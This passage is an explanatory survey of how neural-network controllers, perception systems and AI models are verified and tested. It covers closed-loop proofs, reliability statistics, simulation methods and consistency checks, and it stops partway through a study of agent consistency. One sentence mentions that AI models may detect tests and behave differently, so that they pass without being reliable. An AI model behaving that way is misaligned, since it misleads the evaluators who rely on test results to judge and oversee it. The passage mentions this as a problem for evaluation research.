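ARCH-COMP, a friendly annual competition for closed-loop verification tools, includes a benchmark close to the example car. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's controller as a network with five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds, the network receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed. It outputs an acceleration command.

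The car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, about 108 kilometres an hour. The lead car is 79 to 100 metres ahead and travels at 32 to 32.2 metres per second. It then brakes, with a commanded deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The tools have to prove that for the next 5 seconds the gap stays at or above

10 + 1.4 × the car's own speed,

which is 52 metres at 30 metres per second. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved it, in between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

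The proof rules out a network that speeds up dangerously, but a network that never brakes could still pass. A car that held 30.2 metres per second regardless of the lead car would, in the worst case, still be about 67 metres behind after 5 seconds, and would break the rule only between the sixth and seventh second. The proof also covers only one narrow set of starting speeds. Covering every pair of speeds up to 28 metres per second in ranges this narrow would take 19,600 such proofs for each range of gaps. At 3 seconds each, that is about 16 hours, which is practical, although cases closer to the limit would probably take longer.

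The table gives the results for all 12 benchmarks. "Refuted" means the tool found a violation, and a dash means the tool has no reported result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight (3 controllers) | 3 proved, 2.4–9.0 s | 3 proved, 2.9–7.1 s | 2 proved, 0.04 s each | 3 proved, 0.1–66 s |
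| Simple car steering to a target | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 10.5 s | – | proved, 7.1 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (8 cases) | 3 proved, 5 refuted, at most 0.2 s each | 3 proved, 5 refuted, at most 0.4 s each | – | 2 proved, 2 refuted, at most 0.02 s each |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | refuted, 0.03 s | proved, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum (2 controllers) | 1 refuted, 5.6 s; 1 undecided | 1 proved, 67 s; 1 refuted, 1.2 s | – | 1 proved, 825 s; 1 refuted, 0.4 s |
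| Airplane | refuted, 6.8 s | refuted, 6.1 s | – | refuted, 1.9 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | proved, 5.2 s | proved, 3.2 s | conflicting reports, 0.9 s | proved, 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | – | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | – | undecided |
| Robot navigation (2 controllers) | 2 proved, 2.3 s and 412 s | 2 proved, 22 s and 135 s | 1 proved, 33 s | 1 proved, 7.6 s |
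| Pole balanced on a cart | proved from a smaller starting set, 227 s | undecided | – | – |

immrax's results are not quite comparable with the others because it treats the network as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which is why it refuted the single-pendulum property that the other tools proved. For the attitude benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a refutation in their table but as a proof in their text.

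Ten of the 12 benchmarks have been settled by at least one tool, although for collision avoidance the tools fixed how the pilot responds instead of allowing every response. Nobody has solved spacecraft docking, where the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other craft. The cart with the pole needs a command every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 rounds of the loop, and CORA verified it only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width. The navigation benchmark has two controllers, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster.

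These networks are tiny, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Verifiers handle much larger networks in isolation, but here they have to bound the network's output again at every step, starting from a set that the previous step has already made too large.

### When the input is a picture

The benchmark's controller receives the exact gap, but the example car must estimate it from camera pictures, which nobody can describe exactly. Researchers therefore replace the camera with something they can analyse, such as the kind of picture generator described earlier.

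Much of this work uses TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing that steers an aircraft along the ground. A network uses pictures from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives Boeing's main requirement, to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, and tests it in 30-second simulations.

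In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used a smaller network for the same task, one that reads greyscale pictures of 8 by 16 pixels. They trained a generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. The generator takes in the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation, such as which part of a painted dash is in view. Feeding its output into the steering network makes a single network with four inputs.

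They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed which cells could follow which. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway, within 10 metres of the centreline, from nearly every starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. In the runway cases they could not prove, the aircraft starts near the edge, pointing outwards, and probably has no room to turn. For starts within 10 metres and 10 degrees, the set of cells the aircraft could occupy shrank towards the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds. Once a further step adds no new states, the result holds for all later time. Cai and colleagues later repeated the analysis with tighter bounds, and their final set had 240 cells, compared with 661 from the original method.

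The guarantee again covers only pictures the generator can produce. All its training pictures came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, so the guarantee does not extend to rain, darkness or other airports. Katz and colleagues also had to narrow the range of the two extra inputs, because the generator produced distorted pictures at the extremes. To check how well the generator matched its training pictures, they measured how far each one was from the nearest picture the generator could produce. This distance is useful for comparing generators, but it cannot show that the generator covers what a real camera would see.

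Newer generators make the assumptions easier to inspect. In the braking study by Akinwande and colleagues, the extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so engineers can at least state which conditions a proof covers. On a version with small colour pictures (32 by 32 pixels), their method has settled over 80% of the 10,000 cells, using a simpler distance-estimating network than the one released with the benchmark. In 10 hours of computing, they could verify 120 cells with the simpler network and only 10 with the original, but the original's distance errors are less than half as large. The pictures again come from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates the generator to the camera it replaces.

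### Replacing the camera with its error rates

Another approach replaces the pictures with a record of how often the network is wrong. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for a full-size TaxiNet with 24 layers. They ran it on 11,108 labelled pictures, sorted the headings into three classes, and counted how often the network mistook one class for another. It recognised the three classes correctly in 67.5%, 95.7% and 51.6% of cases.

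These shares become probabilities in a model of the closed loop. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random, with probabilities that depend on the true heading, then applies the steering rule and moves the aircraft. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the chance that the aircraft ever goes more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees. The size of the model depends on the number of classes and not on the size of the network, so this method works for networks far too large for a proof. However, the result is only a probability, and its inputs are estimates from a sample. A confidence interval computed for the result accounts for the sampling error.

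The analysis assumes that the test pictures represent real operation and that conditions never shift. It also assumes that errors in successive estimates are independent, which may matter more because a run of similar errors is what takes an aircraft off the taxiway. For the worst of the three classes, the network is wrong 48.4% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability of five in a row is under 3%. If low sun causes them and stays in view, that probability could be close to 48%.

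In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), the same group leave out the camera and the network and first check that the aircraft would be safe with perfect estimates. An algorithm then works out which sequences of wrong estimates the rest of the system can tolerate. The result is the weakest sufficient assumption, because it forbids only sequences that could lead to a violation. It gives developers an exact requirement for a perception network, which is very hard to write by hand. The group consider it infeasible to prove that the actual network meets this requirement, and suggest using it in training and testing, or as a monitor during operation.

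### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

When no single method covers the whole machine, engineers can use a different one for each part. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for combining the results. Engineers write a contract for each component and support it with a machine-checked proof, simulation tests or an explicit assumption. The tool then works out what the contracts imply for the whole system, and with what probability and confidence.

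The main example is a car with emergency braking that measures distance with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and uses the middle of the three values. If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within a metre, the middle value is too, even if the camera is wrong. In conditions where the manufacturers guarantee both sensors, the distance is provably accurate and needs no testing. These conditions made up 35% of the simulated cases, so all the testing time could go to the other 65%.

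After eight hours of simulation, the combined argument showed that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, with 99.8% confidence. Testing the whole car for the same time supported only 91.55%, a figure the combined argument passed within 15 minutes. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, the combined argument supported 99.81% and testing the whole drone supported 99.61%. Writing the car's proofs by hand took a long time, while Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes. A separate program checks every proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

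The improvement depends on the assumptions by Vin and colleagues that the sensor guarantees hold, the speedometer is accurate, and the brakes perform as specified at least 99% of the time. They left the difference between simulation and reality for later work. They also used a camera component that adds a little random noise to the true distance, rather than a trained detector. A real detector can miss a vehicle completely, including in the same rain or snow that takes the laser outside its guarantee. Two of the three values could then be wrong at the same time, and the middle value could be wrong as a result.

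## Estimating the failure rate by testing before use

Nobody can yet prove that the car's detector will report every pedestrian, but engineers can test it and count its failures. The count supports a claim about the probability of failure on demand, which is

Σ Op(x) · F(x),

summed over every possible input x. Op(x) is the operational profile, the chance that x is the next input in actual use. F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. Bensalem and colleagues note that for a classifier this sum equals what machine-learning researchers call the generalisation error, as long as each input counts in proportion to its use.

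The error rate on a test set therefore estimates reliability only if the set contains each category of image in roughly the same proportion as on the road. Often it doesn't, because developers normally collect balanced data, with similar numbers of each category (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*).

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example of how much the failure rate depends on the mix of questions. OpenAI's older model GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions were nine-tenths of the first kind and one-tenth of the second would get a wrong answer about 13% of the time. If the proportions were reversed, the user would get a wrong answer about 41% of the time.

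The profile is usually uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which estimates failure rates for groups of cooperating AI agents, carries this uncertainty into its results. For the earlier detector that errs more often on rainy nights, if those nights make up between 1% and 5% of use, the failure rate is between 0.15% and 0.35%.

Faults differ so much in how often they cause failures that counting them does not measure the failure rate. Zhao cites a study by Edward Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Testers who look for difficult cases may therefore find many faults worth fixing and still learn little about the failure rate. To estimate it, they need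 tests drawn from the operational profile, or a way to correct for the difference between their tests and that profile.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the system fails on each demand with probability p, and each test is an independent random draw from the profile. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers commonly require enough tests that a system this bad would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

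(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so the number of tests is about 3/p. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, the system must pass about 30,000 tests without failing. If it fails once, supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 tests in total. The rule also works for failures per hour or per mile.

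| Claim | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| At most 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US drivers, 2013) | 275 million miles |
| At most 10⁻⁷ failures per hour | 30 million hours, or 3,400 years |
| At most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

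The last row is the usual target for airliners. Regulators expect no catastrophic failure during the working life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

For self-driving cars, they start from the US record of a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles and suggest a target of one death per billion miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which they round to 10⁻⁷. They doubt the public would accept even this. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said it would be a disaster if driverless cars caused 320 deaths a year in Germany, a tenth of the present number of road deaths. If cars have to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, the target for cars is about as strict as the one for aircraft.

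Airliners meet their target failure rate only because their makers combine testing with a near-complete understanding of the design, which nobody has for a large neural network.

Even the modest claims at the top of the table are justified only if the tests follow the profile, the results are judged correctly, the system does not change in the meantime, and the tests are independent. Images from a drive are not independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, and most show nearly the same scene as the one before. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.

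When developers fix a fault after a failure, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix made no difference than to start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright on this point.

### What a clean record predicts

The 95% in these calculations is the chance that a system with failure rate p would have failed the test, not the chance that a system that passed will work without failure from now on.

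To predict future behaviour, an assessor can use Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate (the prior) and updates it with the test results. Suppose the assessor knows nothing beforehand and treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. After n tests without failure, the chance of passing m more is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

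When m equals n, this probability is just over one half. A detector that has passed 30,000 tests therefore has about even odds of passing another 30,000, and about a 9% chance of passing another 300,000. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which passing 30,000 tests left failure rates up to about one in 10,000 plausible. At that rate, the next 30,000 demands would produce three failures on average.

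Bloomfield and Rushby use the even odds to explain why testing can't show that a system meets the aircraft target. Even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies day and night would still take more than a century.

### Starting with some confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, consider software that has passed a thorough examination of its design. Let P be the probability that it has no faults of the dangerous kind, and q the chance that it fails on one demand if it does have faults. The probability that it survives n demands is

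P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The first term does not shrink as n grows, because fault-free software never fails. But nobody knows q. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore requires only the part of the prior that the assessor can justify, then completes the prior in the way that gives the most pessimistic answer.

Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the software is fault-free, and it has passed n tests. What is the chance that it survives ten times as many demands? Let x = (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that a faulty version would pass the n tests. A faulty version would survive all 11n demands with probability x¹¹, so the answer is

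(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x).

If x is close to 0, a faulty version would almost certainly have failed the tests already. If x is close to 1, its faults are so rare that they will probably not appear in the next 10n demands either. The fraction is nearly 1 in both cases. The worst case is x ≈ 0.784, where the fraction is 0.9534/0.9892, or about 0.964. After 10,000 tests, this corresponds to a fault that causes a failure about once in 41,000 demands. Such a fault would probably escape the tests and then cause a failure in the next 100,000 demands. Spreading the probability over several values of q cannot lower the fraction below this, because x¹¹ curves upwards and a spread of values therefore gives a higher average x¹¹ than a single value with the same average x.

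With a uniform prior, the chance of surviving the same ten-fold period was 9%. Most of the improvement comes from the 95% prior confidence, which alone guarantees at least a 95% chance of survival over any period. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on this ten-fold extension to justify a limited start in service, after which the fleet's experience can extend the claim.

Assessors can also start from a weaker belief than that the system has no faults. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suppose that a company is 90% confident, before any road tests, that its self-driving car is 100 times safer than a human driver. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the company must then drive it 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million without a prior. The 69 million figure assumes the worst case,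 in which the remaining 10% of probability is all on the car being just slightly worse than a human driver, because an unsafe car of that kind is the most likely to pass. The odds in the car's favour therefore start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. If the company is only 10% confident at the start, the car must drive 476 million miles, so using a prior does not always reduce the driving needed.

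A single death during testing makes the gap between the conservative method and ordinary methods much larger. To support a claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor with a uniform prior would need 1.15 billion miles of driving. The conservative method would need 3.88 billion, even with 90% confidence at the start. It also never supports a lower death rate than the one the company was confident about beforehand, however far the car drives.

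Whether a log records the kind of each failure can also affect an assessor's conclusions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a classifier that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. An assessor may be sure that the total failure rate is above zero without knowing anything about the rate of each kind. A good classifier might then almost never intervene needlessly, so one needless intervention could be strong evidence that this classifier is bad. In the worst case, the assessor's confidence falls to zero, and no amount of later success restores it. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the same assessor can eventually regain full confidence. Salako and Muhammad warn that using these less detailed logs can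 be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

### Whether a learned component earns that confidence

Assessors of conventional safety-critical software can sometimes argue that it is possibly perfect. Bensalem and colleagues think this argument is not believable for learned models, because their failures are too easy to find. Salako and Muhammad cite supporting evidence from a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which every detector made errors. Their own method assumes that the classifier is imperfect.

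The counterargument is that the prior can be about a component without machine learning, or about a standard lower than perfection. Zhao, Salako and colleagues point out that self-driving cars usually have simpler safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. If these contain no machine learning, engineers can verify them by conventional methods and base their confidence in the whole car on them, though they also have to consider whether the safety subsystem and the learned system could fail together. Salako and Muhammad show that a prior about an imperfect classifier can work too. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that the classifier meets its accuracy target, based on earlier tests, robustness analyses and experience with similar systems.

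That example sets the target at about one error in nine billion classifications. The figure is illustrative, but no evidence about camera detectors comes close to supporting a rate that low, so Bensalem and colleagues seem to be right about the detector. The small cruise controller is a better candidate because a proof about its closed loop could justify high confidence that it has none of the faults the proof rules out, if the model of the car is accurate and rounding errors are controlled. For the car as a whole, most of the confidence would have to come from a conventional subsystem, which would still need information about where the other traffic is.

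### Adding up local robustness

Developers could get more out of their test images if each image also provided evidence about similar ones. Dong and colleagues propose a reliability assessment model that does this for classifiers. It has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate from collected data how often an input in actual use falls into each cell.
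3. Sample inputs in each cell and measure what share of them the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error share by its frequency of use, and add up the results.

The third step measures robustness as a proportion, so a cell in which the system gets one input in a million wrong adds almost nothing to the total. The verifiers described earlier instead search for a single counterexample.

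Dong and colleagues demonstrated the method on a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier has to label points in a square. Points with different labels in the data were always at least 0.004013 apart, so the researchers divided the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. They also tried two other sets of points, one sparse and one dense.

| Data | Error on test set | Average error over cells | Error weighted by use |
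|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens case, weighting raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49% because points occur most often near the boundary between the two labels, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

The gap between the estimates and the test errors is harder to accept, because if the test points are a fair sample of use, the 8% error on them already estimates the quantity that the method puts at 0.83%. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the robustness of these classifiers. Another likely cause is how the method labels cells that contain no data. It takes the correct label from a vote among the classifier's own predictions, so if the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts it as right. This would matter most where data are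 sparse, and the gap is widest there.

The reported uncertainty is doubtful too. For the Siemens data, Dong and colleagues give a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899% with 97.5% confidence. Their formula gives that limit only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the limit is about 0.88%.

Images have far too many possible cells for the method to examine them all, so it measures robustness around a sample of pictures. A second network first compresses each picture into 8 or 16 numbers, which makes it feasible to estimate how often each type of picture occurs. Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and an oil barrel. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images altered to fool it, lowered the estimated failure rate.

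On a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs, adversarial training lowered the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss can cancel the benefit of greater robustness. A carmaker that compared only robustness scores could therefore choose the less reliable detector.

### Simulating rare failures

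Simulated tests are cheap and hurt nobody, but most of the effort is wasted if testers draw situations at random. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 1,000, and the example car fails to brake in time in one out of 100 such cases. Testers who simulated randomly drawn trips would then see an average of one failure per 100,000 runs.

In importance sampling, testers see more failures by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correct the estimate for this. If half the runs contain a sharp cut-in, 10,000 runs produce about 50 failures. Cut-ins are 500 times as common in these runs as on the road, so each failure counts as 1/500. This gives the correct failure rate of (50/500)/10,000, or one in 100,000.

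The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the testers know how often cars actually cut in. Their guess about what is dangerous also matters, because a single failure in the ordinary half of the runs would count as about two failures and raise the estimate to about 21 in 100,000.

Multilevel splitting needs less advance knowledge of where failures occur. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, testers could find the runs in which the gap falls below 20 metres, start many new runs from those moments, find the ones in which it falls below 10 metres, and so on until some runs end in a collision. If one run in ten gets from each level to the next, six levels are enough to estimate a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 runs per level, that takes 6,000 runs, whereas ordinary sampling would need millions. Dong and colleagues use a version of this technique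 to measure the share of inputs close to an image that cause errors, when that share is very small.

Deliberately testing a car in dangerous situations doesn't always make it safer than testing it in random driving. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods for a car with a single fault that developers fix once they find it. Suppose testers divide their effort equally among 100 types of situation, and the fault shows up in only one of them. Equal division gives that type ten times as many tests as random driving would if it makes up 0.1% of real driving, but only a twentieth as many if it makes up 20%.

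These estimates all describe the simulated car. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated and a real-world estimate into three parts: chance variation in the simulated sample, chance variation in the real one, and the simulator's bias. More runs reduce chance variation but not the bias.

They illustrate this with invented figures. A car has 17 near-misses in 500 situations on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates agree to within 2 percentage points, but the data give only 83% confidence. Another 2,000 runs raise it to 91%. After the testers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs, and the confidence rises to just over 95%.

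With the improved simulator, 50,000 runs put the near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. That range describes only the simulator's rate, and the 500 road situations are compatible with a rate on the road of anything from about 1.8% to 5%. The method is also unsuitable for rare events, as its designers acknowledge. Agreement within 2 percentage points cannot support a claim of one failure in 10,000, and a small road sample would probably contain no failures to compare. Confidence in the simulator then has to come from knowing how accurately it models the brakes, the road surface and the sensors.

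### When use differs from the tests

Every method described so far assumes that the tests resemble later use. The assumption fails if the car moves to a place with different weather or traffic, or if its makers retrain the detector. The old test results are still useful after such a change, but they may be weaker evidence than they seem.

Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculate how much more testing the car that has driven 69 million miles needs when it moves to a second city. If the company is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further tests. If it is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million more miles without a death to support the same claim there. If it is 80% sure, the car needs about 170 million, more than twice what the first city required. The figures are the same for a new software version in the old city. The 80% case requires so many miles because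 the company's strong initial confidence was only about the first city or version, and it is less confident that the second is no worse.

AI models can also suspect that they are being tested, a problem that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test can pass without being reliable in use.

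## Testing whether a system agrees with itself

Counting failures requires knowing the right answer to every test. For the detector, people must mark each vehicle and pedestrian in each picture, which is slow. For some systems, nobody knows the right answers. Engineers can still find some failures by comparing a system's outputs with each other, because some pairs of outputs cannot both be right.

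### Same picture, mirrored picture, next picture

Engineers can give a system the same input twice, such as one camera picture, and compare its answers. They can also compare its answers for different inputs that should get equivalent answers, such as a picture and its mirror image. Or they can compare its answers for successive moments of one scene, such as two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart.

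A system can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares the survey answers of language models with those of people. The model Scout repeated its answer about 93% of the time, but it also contradicted itself on opposing statements about personality roughly 21% of the time. Both figures were higher than for people.

Consistency is a hyperproperty, a claim about two or more runs together. A single run can break an ordinary rule, such as "never accelerate when the gap is under five metres", but showing inconsistency takes at least two. If the detector reports a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, only a second, conflicting report would show that it is inconsistent, even if the first report is wrong. Two successive frames also count as two runs, because the detector processes each picture from scratch.

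### Proving agreement with two copies of a network

Verifiers normally check properties of a single run. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* describes self-composition, which lets them check properties of two runs by placing two copies of the network side by side and treating them as one larger network. The input condition then relates the two inputs, the output condition relates the two outputs, and a counterexample is a pair of runs.

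The toy network from earlier, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between 0 and 1, shows how this works. Suppose the property is that whenever two inputs are within 0.1 of each other, their outputs are too. Each output lies between 0 and 0.5, so bounding the copies separately allows a difference of 0.5, which is too loose. Splitting both copies at 0.5 proves the property:

- If both inputs are at most 0.5, each output equals its input, so the outputs differ by exactly as much as the inputs.
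- If both inputs are at least 0.5, both outputs are 0.5.
- If the inputs are on opposite sides of 0.5, the smaller one is its own output and the larger one gives 0.5. Since 0.5 lies between the two inputs, the outputs differ by no more than the inputs do.

The last case can occur in two ways, depending on which copy gets the smaller input, so each neuron has four combinations instead of the two it has in a single copy. In general, self-composition squares the worst-case number of combinations, from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰ for a network with 300 neurons.

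*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) reports that verifiers available in 2017 could not handle robustness over all pairs of inputs, but that later work has shown this is feasible. A possible reason is that real networks use only a small part of the combinations available to them. Proving such robustness is plausible for the cruise controller. For the detector, engineers would first have to define "two pictures of the same scene", which is about as hard as specifying what counts as a pedestrian.

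Self-composition also cannot show that a deployed network gives the same output when run twice on the same input, because any difference would come from rounding or random choices, which the proof leaves out.

### Testing without correct answers

Metamorphic testing runs the system to check rules about pairs of outputs. A tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, then checks whether the output changes accordingly.

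Suppose the detector reports a cyclist 30 metres ahead on the right. The tester mirrors the picture and runs the detector again. It should report a cyclist 30 metres ahead on the left. If it reports an empty road, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, although the test doesn't show which. If 10,000 unlabelled pictures produce 50 such conflicts, at least 50 of the 20,000 outputs (0.25%) are wrong. The test gives no upper limit on the number of errors, because both outputs of a pair can be wrong in the same way.

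The rule has to hold for the correct answers. Mirroring a picture doesn't change distances, but it makes road signs unreadable, so a mirror rule could wrongly fail a network that reads speed limits. Adding thick fog may hide a pedestrian, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily show a fault. Including rules that require the output to change also helps. A detector that always reports an empty road passes every mirror test, but it fails if the tester pastes a pedestrian into the picture and expects one more person in the list.

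Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, apply the method to systems whose answers people cannot grade. They write a rule as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …),

where P is a relation between the inputs and Q is the relation that must then hold between the right answers. If the system's outputs break Q, they cannot all be right.

Their main example is Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Nobody knows the correct rating for most positions, but swapping the two sides' pieces along with whose turn it is shouldn't change the rating. The rating also shouldn't change after a forced move (the only legal one) or after the move Leela recommends. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position shouldn't change it either.

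| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing a forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The first row is not quite comparable with the others, because it uses the largest difference across seven rotations and reflections of each position, and the positions are artificial and rare in real games. Still, 0.09% of 200,000 is about 180 positions in which Leela was badly wrong at least once. In one position from a master-level game, playing Leela's recommended move cut its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%.

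Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they replaced random sampling with an algorithm that evolved positions to maximise the disagreement. The percentages therefore depend on how testers choose the positions, and they are not failure rates for actual play.

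The same method found errors in language models of the time. GPT-4 predicted sporting records that got worse in later years, and GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally picks each one at random from likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

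The differences start with rounding, which makes a long sum depend on the order of its additions. When the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last digit. This counts against the explanation engineers had commonly given, that parallel processors cause the differences because their cores may finish in an unpredictable order.

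The lab traced the variation to other people's requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and its software chooses a fast order of additions for that size. One core can compute a whole sum in a large batch, but in a small batch this would leave some cores idle, so the software may divide each sum between several cores and combine the parts. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference from the changed order can change which one ranks first, and all the later text builds on that choice.

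The remedy is to fix the order of additions for every batch size, even if this leaves some cores idle. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running language models. Normally, one prompt gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials. With the deterministic option, every prompt in the test gave only one output.

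These counts measure different texts rather than errors, since two differently worded answers can both be right. A deterministic model also repeats its mistakes exactly, so running it 1,000 times on one prompt gives no more information about its accuracy than running it once.

The car's detector can avoid the batch problem by processing one picture at a time on one known processor. But if engineers test it in a data centre on batches of 200 pictures, the rounding may differ from the car's, and a borderline detection could change. Final tests are more convincing if they use the car's hardware and batch size.

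### Measuring consistency separately from accuracy

AI agents have more ways to be inconsistent because each run involves many decisions. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 research questions that require web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26.

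Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The study measured four qualities:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated attempts succeed or fail alike, take similar steps and cost similar amounts.
- **Robustness** is the share of the original accuracy that remains after a change. The researchers reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered data formats.
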